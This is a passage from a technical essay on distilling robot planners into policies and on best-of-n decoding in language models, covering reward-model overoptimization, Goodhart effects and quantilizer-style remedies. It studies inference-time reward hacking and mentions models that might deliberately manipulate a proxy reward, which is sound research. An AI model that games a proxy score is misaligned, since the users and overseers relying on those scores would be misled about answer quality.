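One reader suggested training a second model on a quantilizer's selected outputs. Roboticists already do something similar. A planner repeats its search in every control cycle, even in states it has encountered many times. To avoid this repetition, engineers train a neural network to output the action that the search would have chosen. Such a network is a *policy*, a function from states to actions, and training it this way is called *distillation*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the optimization as amortized into the policy's parameters, meaning that it happens during training and the machine no longer has to solve a planning problem before each action.

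### From recorded plans to a network

Distillation has three steps.

1. Run the planner and record each state $x$ with the action $u$ that the planner chose.
2. Train a policy $\pi(u \mid x)$ to give the recorded actions a high probability.
3. Let the policy control the machine alone, or use it as the proposal distribution for the next search.

The second step is usually behavioural cloning, which maximizes the average of $\ln \pi(u \mid x)$ over the records. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* that this minimizes the KL divergence from the planner's action distribution to the policy's. CEM fits its Gaussian to the elites by the same rule, but behavioural cloning fits one network for all states at once. Like MPPI, a policy that outputs a single Gaussian can average routes to the left and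 right of an obstacle and steer into it.

The records may also cover too few states. A small mistake can take the policy to a state the planner never visited, where the policy has no example to copy. Byravan and colleagues let the planner choose about half of the actions during training and the policy choose the rest, so the records included the policy's mistakes. This worked better than letting the planner choose every action.

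### Expert iteration

*Expert iteration* repeats three steps: the policy proposes candidates, the search improves on them, and the policy learns to copy the result. Each new search starts from the improved policy. Programs that learned to play Go used the same loop with a tree search.

Suppose a policy outputs a number with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and larger numbers are better. Each search keeps the best of ten draws, which averages 1.54 above the policy's mean. If distillation moves the policy's mean to that average and leaves the noise unchanged, five rounds of search and distillation raise the mean by 7.7 standard deviations. The original policy would produce a number that high about once in 140 trillion draws. The final policy's KL divergence from the original is 43 bits, although no single search provided more than about two bits.

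If the search cannot improve on a poor policy, the policy learns to copy its own bad behaviour and the loop stalls. Byravan and colleagues therefore combine cloning with a reinforcement-learning objective that favours actions with a high estimated return.

### TD-MPC2

Much of the recent work builds on the system that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) introduced in *TD-MPC2*. It has five learned parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers $z$, a dynamics model predicts the next $z$, and a reward model predicts the immediate reward $R$. A value function $Q$ estimates the total future reward after an action, and a policy proposes actions. The planner looks only three steps ahead and maximizes

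$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, u_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, u_H), \qquad H = 3$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

The search combines CEM with MPPI. In each round, the planner scores 512 action sequences, 24 from the policy and the rest from a Gaussian. It keeps the best 64 as elites, weights them exponentially by score, and refits the Gaussian's mean and spread. It runs six rounds, or eight if the action has at least 20 dimensions, and then draws the first action from the final Gaussian. Exact selection of the top eighth would provide 3 bits per round, or 18 bits over six rounds, not counting the weights within the elites.

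Because the horizon is so short, most of the score comes from $Q$. If the reward is the same at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the three predicted rewards make up 3% of the total and $Q$ the other 97%. The search therefore relies heavily on what earlier training stored in $Q$.

TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with a high $Q$, with a bonus for randomness, so the planner influences the policy only by collecting training data. The policy is therefore not strictly a distilled planner.

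### Planner, policy and both together

Byravan and colleagues compared search and proposals on a simulated four-legged "ant" and a small humanoid robot. They cloned the proposal from a successful agent but did not include the task's goal in the proposal's input. The table shows the rewards for CEM with a learned model, up to 2,000 samples and a 30-step horizon.

| Task | Proposal alone | Search from plain noise | Search from the proposal | Successful agent |
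|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walk forward | 615 | 280 | 1,222 | 1,580 |
| Ant, reach target poses | 56 | 365 | 349 | 650 |
| Humanoid, walk forward | 277 | 9 | 338 | 480 |
| Humanoid, reach target poses | 36 | 19 | 100 | 730 |

On three of the four tasks, the combination beat both of its parts. A perfect model did not make up for a poor proposal. When the planner used the true simulator but proposed actions from plain noise, the humanoid scored only 13 for walking forward.

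The next experiments trained policies from scratch. On the pose tasks, a policy that learned from the planner's data by reinforcement learning alone did no better than an ordinary model-free policy when run without the planner. With the cloning objective added, the policy did better than the model-free one and performed as well without planning as with it. On the simpler walking tasks, cloning made little difference.

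TD-MPC2 has a similar gap between its planner and its policy. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) closed most of it by adding expert iteration, which trains the policy to match the planner's action distribution. Their method, BMPC, saves computation by storing the planner's earlier results and recalculating only a few, equivalent to 0.8% of the training samples, whereas earlier methods recalculated at least 99%.

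*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports how trained agents of both kinds perform without search. The averages below cover eight tasks per benchmark, with three training runs each. The HumanoidBench row leaves out the Reach task because its scores run into the thousands and would dominate the average.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 with search | TD-MPC2 policy alone | BMPC with search | BMPC policy alone |
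|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return) | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 67% | 38% | 58% | 83% |
| HumanoidBench (return) | 150 | 34 | 289 | 187 |

Without search, TD-MPC2's score on a humanoid walking task fell from 899 to 142, while BMPC's rose from 917 to 930. BMPC still benefited from search on HumanoidBench, where the robots are harder to control. On Meta-World, BMPC's policy scored higher than its planner, but with so few training runs the difference could be chance.

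TD-MPC2 performed better when Wang and colleagues used a distilled policy both to guide its planner and to train its value function. Using the policy only to guide the planner did not improve performance, so a better proposal does not explain BMPC's advantage.

### When planner and policy disagree

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, explain why the value function becomes inaccurate. In TD-MPC2, $Q$ estimates the return from following the policy, but the planner collects the data. If $Q$ is too high for actions that the policy would take but the planner never does, no data corrects the error. The estimates were 15% too high on a simple hopping task, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 action dimensions.

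Better planning can delay the correction of the value function that the planner depends on. One example is a small world with two possible end states. A planner that starts on the left finds a reward of 10 nearby and always takes it, so it never visits the other end state, whose estimated value is too high. When it starts on the right, that estimate leads it to the worse end state. A policy that pursued the highest estimate would have visited the overrated state at once and exposed the error.

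Lin and colleagues' remedy is to reward the policy for choosing actions that are likely under the stored planner distributions. This more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on HumanoidBench. Pure cloning did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it, which suggests that staying close to the planner's data mattered more than the exact objective.

Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, treat TD-MPC2 and BMPC as two ends of one scale. Their policy maximizes $Q$ minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the planner's action distribution $\mu$. For a fixed $Q$, the best policy is

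$$\pi(u \mid x) \propto \mu(u \mid x)\, e^{Q(x,u)/\lambda}$$

This is the MPPI formula with the planner as the base distribution and $Q$ in place of $-J$. At a very high $\lambda$, the policy copies the planner, as in BMPC, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, it only maximizes $Q$, as in TD-MPC2. With intermediate values of $\lambda$, the policy learned faster and performed better than at either extreme, including on tasks where both extremes failed.

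Serra-Gomez and colleagues also found that BMPC's released code minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one its paper describes, and that the direction noticeably affects performance. Because stored plans come from many older versions of the planner, they train a separate network to summarize these plans and protect the policy from outdated ones. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) builds on TD-MPC2 to adapt the amount of planning to the situation.

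### Where the optimization resides

A distilled policy outputs one action without comparing it with any other, so search contributes zero bits at run time. Its behaviour can still be very far from random, as in the example of five repetitions.

Dream-MPC comes close to this case. It draws five candidate action sequences from a policy, improves each with one gradient step and executes the first action of the best. This takes 15 one-step predictions per action, compared with 9,216 for the standard search. It scored higher than the standard search on all three benchmarks when it used BMPC's policy, for example 725 against 711 on DeepMind Control. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it scored 433 on DeepMind Control, against 657 for the standard search.

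Without the gradient step, the method is essentially best-of-five, which provides at most 2.3 bits of optimization. On a running humanoid, this version scored 496, compared with 458 for the policy alone and 531 for the full method. Nearly all of the optimization on this task was in the policy that proposed the candidates. When Spieler and Behnke replaced that policy with a Gaussian, the score fell to 7, even with 512 candidates and five gradient steps.

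An engineer can test whether a controller is still optimizing as it runs by changing the cost without retraining. If the target for the trolley moves from 4 metres to 5, a planner heads for 5 metres in the next cycle, while a policy distilled for the old target keeps stopping at 4. But a policy can pass this test without searching if the target is one of its inputs, as in Byravan and colleagues' pose tasks.

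A planner can also fail the test. MPPI's result depends on its base distribution as well as the cost, and, as Honda notes, that distribution can come from a pre-trained policy. Suppose a policy samples $u$ with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and the new cost is $(u+2)^2$, which is lowest at −2. At $\lambda = 1$, the ideal MPPI plan is 1.92, whereas with a standard deviation of 1 it would be −0.67. If every cycle starts from the same narrow policy, the plan stays near 2 even though the search uses the new cost. TD-MPC2 draws most of its candidates from sources other than its policy, but its $Q$ would still reflect the old reward, so the planner would account for a new reward only over its three-step horizon.

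If an engineer enters a heavier load in the planner's simulator, the planner can adjust its next plan. A distilled policy has no simulator to edit, so it has to detect the change from its observations or be retrained.

The amount of computation at run time is easier to vary. Removing the search lowered TD-MPC2's score on the walking humanoid by 84% but did not lower BMPC's, although both normally run the same kind of search. Wang and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation, the estimated value of the chosen plan minus the average estimated value of the policy's proposals. In TD-MPC2 this difference kept growing during training on the hardest tasks, so by the model's estimate the search was adding more and more. Some of that gain may be model error, since Spieler and Behnke found that a longer horizon or more gradient steps sometimes lowered the real score.

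### Is a distilled policy an optimizer?

*Selection vs Control* criticizes Evan Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires a system to search internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer by this definition, because the search for a good shape happened while it was being designed.

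By this definition, TD-MPC2's planner is an optimizer, but a distilled policy is not, unless the network has learned to run a search of its own. This is true even if the policy copies the planner's actions perfectly. BMPC with its search switched on counts as an optimizer, even on tasks where the search barely improves performance.

Demski objects that the definition leaves out controllers much more capable than a bottle cap. A plant achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment without any apparent search, and a controller of this kind could push strongly towards a bad outcome. Demski also observes that people often use search to design effective controllers, and that search turns into control as options become harder to evaluate. Distillation takes a planner to the limit of this process, where it cannot test any options and must output one that is already good.

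Whether the search happened during training or just before the action matters little for predicting behaviour in familiar states. The definition is more useful for unfamiliar states and changed goals, because a planner can search for a new plan while a policy can only extend what it has learned. Byravan and colleagues note that model-free policies often generalize poorly outside the situations they were trained on.

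### Distilling a model's errors

Distillation copies all of a planner's choices, including those that scored well only because the model was wrong. In the earlier tyre-grip example, the model predicts a gain of $u$ from extra speed $u$ in a corner, but the true value is $u - u^2/4$. Suppose a policy starts at zero extra speed and is trained by expert iteration in this model, with ten candidates per search. Its extra speed is 1.54 after one round, 3.08 after two and 4.62 after three, while the true value goes from 0.95 to 0.71 to −0.71. Each search selects only weakly, but each starts from the result of the last. Switching the search off after the third round doesn't help, because the policy has already learned to drive at 4.62.

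A rare fault has a different effect, because averaging spreads its error across every command. Suppose the right command is 1.5 metres, but a simulator fault makes the planner choose 5 metres in 9.5% of searches. A network that learns the average command will output 1.83 metres every time, which is 0.33 metres too high.

Repairing the model helps a planner in its next cycle, but it helps a distilled policy only after someone reruns the planner and retrains the policy on the new plans. Plans stored before the repair can keep the old mistake in the training data.

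Behavioural cloning trains the policy to copy the planner's actions whether or not they worked. Boyalakuntla and colleagues therefore give more weight to planner actions that earned high real returns, so that plans that only looked good in the model have less influence. Evers and colleagues' disagreement penalty, which applies only when the planner produces training examples, has a similar purpose. The policy constraint from Lin and colleagues instead discourages the policy from exploiting errors in $Q$, but a policy that stays close to the planner also copies actions that exploit errors in the model.

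New experience can correct these errors if the machine visits the states where they matter, but training on fixed data provides no new experience. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) reports scores for TD-MPC2 on 12 fixed datasets from a simulated cheetah and a hopping robot. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The highest final score was 7.0, or 12.8 with an added cloning objective. Even on recordings of expert behaviour, TD-MPC2 scored −1.7 and 0.7. These scores do not isolate the cause, but expert recordings contain few of the bad actions that a planner might try, so $Q$ can easily overrate those actions. Hansen and colleagues had much better results with fixed data from 240 agents, whose behaviour ranged from random to expert. Their largest model averaged 70.6 out of 100 across 80 tasks.

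## Best-of-n decoding in language models

Language models can use the same kind of search to generate text. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the text so far. In best-of-$n$ decoding, the candidates are complete answers to a prompt, and a *reward model* scores them. The reward model is a second network, usually trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one.

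Each part of a planner has a counterpart here.

| Planner | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | One token, or a block of tokens |
| Dynamics model | Appending the action to the text |
| Rollout | A continuation drawn from the language model |
| Proposal distribution | The language model |
| Cost $J$ | Minus the reward model's score |

Best-of-n decoding differs most from robot planning in its dynamics. A robot's simulator can have the wrong friction value, but the result of appending a token is exactly predictable, so any error that misleads the selection must be in the score. The user also receives exactly the text that the reward model scored, whereas a robot may slip while carrying out its plan. One unselected draw from a language model is usually a usable answer, but a robot that executed one draw of Gaussian noise might well fall over.

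Choosing among whole answers is selection without feedback, since no new information arrives between the first token and the last. Blockwise best-of-$n$ is closer to MPC because it chooses a short block, appends it and draws new continuations from the longer text. But an MPC controller measures a state that it could not fully predict, whereas the decoder's text contains only the prompt and the blocks already chosen. Choosing again therefore adds more selection but no new information about the world.

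An agent that uses tools does have a feedback loop. If a coding agent runs a test after each edit, the error message may contain information that neither the language model nor the reward model predicted, and the agent can use it to choose the next edit. Like a planner, the agent also has to predict the effects of its actions. To compare five commands before running one, it has to guess their results or try them in a copy of the system, because it cannot undo some commands, such as one that deletes the only copy of a file.

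### Choosing block by block

A reward model that scores complete answers cannot directly rank half-finished ones. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a *prefix scorer* to do this by estimating the average final reward if the base model finished the text from a given point. The value function $Q$ in TD-MPC2 serves a similar purpose.

One version of the scorer learns to predict, from every point in a sampled answer, the reward that the finished answer received. The other learns by moving each estimate towards the average of its estimates one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text.

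The decoder can apply the scorer to single tokens. If $Q(z)$ is the base model's probability for token $z$ and $V(z)$ is the estimated value of the text after adding it, the decoder draws from

$$P(z) \propto Q(z)\, e^{V(z)/\lambda}$$

This is the MPPI formula without sampling error, since the vocabulary is finite and the decoder can compute every token's weight. In the blockwise version, the decoder draws $n$ continuations of $B$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and repeats until the answer ends. A reader can see each block as soon as the decoder has chosen it, whereas ordinary best-of-$n$ has to finish all $n$ answers before it can show any text.

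Mudgal and colleagues first rewarded the model for writing long answers, because length is easy to measure without error. Blockwise decoding with six candidates gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. When the reward came from human preferences, for helpful and harmless dialogue and for summaries, blockwise decoding beat some methods that retrain the model but did not do as well as best-of-$n$. Smaller blocks generally did worse on the dialogue task. On that task, the prefix scorers matched 63% of held-out human preferences, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

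Beirami and colleagues write that blockwise decoding generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. They cite Mudgal and colleagues for this and did not measure it themselves, so the main evidence is the length experiment. They contribute an upper bound on the KL divergence. Each block adds at most as much as ordinary best-of-$n$ does, so the total is at most the best-of-$n$ figure times the average number of blocks.

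Decoding with fewer samples can therefore apply just as much selection. Six candidates provide up to 0.96 nats per block, so the limit after four blocks is 3.83 nats, already above the 2.93 nats of best-of-50. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* (2025) gives a more extreme example. It scored answers on several objectives and looked at the lowest score. Four candidates per 16-token block did better than best-of-16 on whole answers of 256 tokens. The blockwise decoder generates a quarter as many tokens but may apply more optimization pressure, since its limit is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

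Selection pressure can build up so quickly because each choice concerns only the block the decoder is about to append. In MPC, each search spreads that pressure over the whole horizon, and most of it falls on actions the planner will revise later.

### Drawing one answer by weight

MPPI averages its samples, which is impossible with texts. *Soft best-of-$n$* instead draws one answer with probability proportional to its MPPI weight, with the reward model's score $r$ in place of $-J$. The answer it outputs has therefore always been scored, unlike MPPI's average.

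As $n$ grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches $Q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, up to a constant. This is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the weights to approximate this result without training a model. With the weight spread over 8,192 answers per prompt, true reward followed the same overall trend as with best-of-$n$.

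### The rise and fall of the true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how the true reward changes as $n$ grows, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive to collect at this scale, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they used best-of-$n$ to select answers by proxy score and measured the gold scores of the selected answers.

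Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. With the average gold score of an unselected answer set to zero, the results fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

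The slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so the gold score peaks there with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score returns to zero at twice this distance, or four times the KL divergence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is 1.25, at 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. Best-of-$n$ can easily pass this point, but the score then falls slowly. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples and would not reach zero until about 200 billion.

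According to Gao and colleagues, regressional Goodhart lowers $\alpha$, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the gold score's later fall, and therefore $\beta$, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked the correct answer, a sponge (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With 30,000, it picked a pothole (gold 0.55). The curve is smooth only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

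A larger language model did not make the problem worse. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started from a better score and gained less. The amount of data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

The experiment's main weakness is that another model supplied the true reward, so the measured curves omit any error this gold model makes in judging what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formula may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

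### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $m$, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 answers.

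Their theory treats each possible answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt, and the KL divergence may be at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pm)\}}$$

The first term is Mroueh's limit, which applies to any selection method. The second term comes from limited knowledge, since the $m$ comparisons cover at most $2m$ answers, and about $2pm$ of these are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the other answers, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those $2pm$.

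Stronger selection therefore helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln(pm)$. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain in reward grows much more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The measured peaks followed the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\ln m}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between models, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{m}$ and 57.1% for one in $m$. A curve in $\ln m$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, but the predicted curve had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

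The theory is better at explaining why the gain levels off than why it falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so an answer about which the data provide no information gets an average score. Selecting harder with such a proxy can stop helping but does no harm. Real reward models sometimes give very high scores to answers about which their training data provide little information. They also generalize from one answer to similar ones, which the theory's assumption of independent rewards rules out.

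### The dispute over large n

A fitted curve describes typical errors, but a guarantee has to cover the worst ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the reward model has a small mean squared error on answers from the base model. Call the square root of that error $\varepsilon$. They construct a case in which the expected true reward of best-of-$n$ falls short of a better model's by at least

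$$0.95\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{32}}\;\varepsilon$$

which is $1.7\varepsilon$ for 100 samples and $5.3\varepsilon$ for 1,000.

In this case, the base model gives a particular answer with a probability of about $3/n$. A large error on such a rare answer adds little to the average error, but a batch of $n$ samples contains it at least 95% of the time. If this answer accounted for all of the reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, the answer's score could be wrong by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$, or about $18\varepsilon$ for 1,000 samples.

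The growth with $\sqrt{n}$ is close to the worst possible. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the average under $Q$ of $(P/Q - 1)^2$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average size of the error after selection is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$. Mroueh shows that $\chi^2$ is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ for best-of-$n$, so the average error is at most $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or about $22\varepsilon$ for 1,000 samples. This limit is much higher than the earlier one of 3.44 standard deviations for normally distributed errors because it allows for rare, large errors.

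Drawing few samples avoids these errors but may miss the best answers. The number of samples needed depends on *coverage*, roughly the probability that the base model gives to a better model's answers. If the better model gives its good answers 100 times as often as the base model, best-of-$n$ needs on the order of 100 samples to find one.

Huang and colleagues' alternative discourages answers that the base model would rarely produce by maximizing the predicted reward minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base model. For best-of-$n$, this divergence grows roughly as $n/2$, while the KL divergence grows only as $\ln n$, so a chi-squared penalty is much more sensitive than a KL penalty to rare answers that selection has made common. With the right penalty, the method has the best possible guarantee under their assumptions, and drawing more samples does not make it worse.

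Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-$n$ in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block also worked on, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did better than the pessimistic method, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples. Under the earlier theory, best-of-$n$ is also optimal when every answer is either right or wrong.

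They argue that the theory used the wrong measures for other tasks. People usually compare answers instead of giving them numerical scores, so the natural measure of success is the *win rate*, the probability that a chosen answer beats an ordinary one from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error similarly, using the pairwise error $e$, the probability that the reward model ranks two ordinary answers differently from the true preference, with ties again counting as half. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not $e$ or the answer that best-of-$n$ chooses.

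They compare best-of-$n$ with any target model $T$. Let $\mathcal{E}_c$ be the part of $T$'s probability that exceeds $c$ times the base model's probability. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-$n$ falls short of $T$'s by at most

$$n\,e\ln\frac{1}{e} \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{n/\ln(1/e)}$$

The first term grows with $n$ because more samples find more errors, and the second shrinks because they also find more of the answers that $T$ would give. Sriraman and Block prove that, with the best $n$, best-of-$n$ has a guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the best that any rule for choosing among samples can achieve.

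This does not contradict the earlier result, because the construction by Huang and colleagues relies on rare answers with very large differences in reward, and a win rate counts each of these as only one lost comparison. Each method can do badly by the other paper's standard. When success is measured by win rate, the pessimistic method can be worse than a simpler rule by an arbitrarily large factor, and a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about expected reward.

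The better measure depends on the possible harm. If a model gives a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a disastrous one the other time, its win rate is 99%. That may be a fair summary for creative writing but is a poor one for medical advice.

The guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. The one used by Mudgal and colleagues disagreed with 29% of held-out preferences, although some of this was probably label noise. With $e = 0.29$ and a constant factor of 1, the first term exceeds 1 with only three samples, which makes the guarantee trivial because two win rates can never differ by more than 1. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, so their result supports best-of-$n$ mainly by showing that other rules have no better guarantee.

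### Keeping n from causing harm

According to both papers, too large an $n$ can make best-of-$n$ worse. Independent normal errors never cause true reward to fall, so the inevitable rise and fall described earlier, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* by Khalaf and colleagues, cannot apply to every kind of error. Sriraman and Block count Khalaf and colleagues' method among several remedies that lack guarantees substantially better than those of best-of-$n$.

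Their own remedy is to draw $n$ answers and return a random one from the top fraction $q$. This is a quantilizer with the language model as its base distribution, although they arrive at it by penalizing $\mathcal{E}_{1/q}$ instead of limiting hidden harm. Up to a constant factor, its win rate falls short of $T$'s by at most

$$\mathcal{E}_{1/q} + \frac{e}{q} + \frac{1}{n}$$

The number of samples now appears only in the last term, so drawing more can only improve the guarantee. With $q = 0.01$, the method picks from the top ten of 1,000 answers or the top 100 of 10,000. The larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the cutoff for the top 1%, but the selection is no stricter. Someone still has to choose $q$, and a very small value brings back the old problem through the middle term. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-$n$ to remain the usual choice wherever people can tune $n$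 instead.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ also achieves a high win rate for its KL divergence from the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate against the base model, as judged by the score it selects on, is at most $n/(n+1)$. The comparison uses $n+1$ answers drawn from the base model, one for the base model and $n$ for best-of-$n$. Without ties, the base model's answer is the best with probability $1/(n+1)$ and best-of-$n$ wins otherwise, so its win rate is exactly $n/(n+1)$, or 90.9% with ten samples.

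A 2024 paper by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, which introduced the BoNBoN method, found that best-of-n's win rate is nearly the highest possible at the same KL divergence from the base model. The result assumes that each individual answer has a very small probability. The best possible distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with its rank by reward among the base model's answers. At best-of-10's divergence of 1.40 nats, this distribution would have a win rate of 90.95%, compared with 90.91% for best-of-10. Sampling until an answer's reward passes a fixed threshold would give 87.7% at the same divergence. All these figures use the reward model to decide which answer wins, so they don't measure whether its judgement is right.

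BoNBoN also trains a model to produce best-of-$n$ answers in a single draw, much as engineers distill a planner into a policy. The training can use the exact formula derived earlier, in which best-of-$n$ multiplies an answer's probability by $n(1-s)^{n-1}$, where $s$ is the share of the base model's answers that score at least as well. For $n = 8$, an answer better than 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

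BoNBoN trains on the best answer in each batch and also on the contrast between the best and the worst, because copying only the best would ignore the other seven. The trainer does not have to guess how strongly to push the two apart, because the formula gives the average difference between the logarithms of their multipliers. This difference is $(n-1)H_{n-1}$, where $H_{n-1}$ is a harmonic number as before, which is 18.1 nats for eight samples.

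A model that exactly reproduces the output distribution of best-of-8 needs one draw where the original model needed eight. Drawing eight answers from this copy and keeping the best by the same score gives the same distribution as best-of-64 from the original model, with a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the original. Counting only the eight samples drawn from the copy therefore underestimates the total selection applied.
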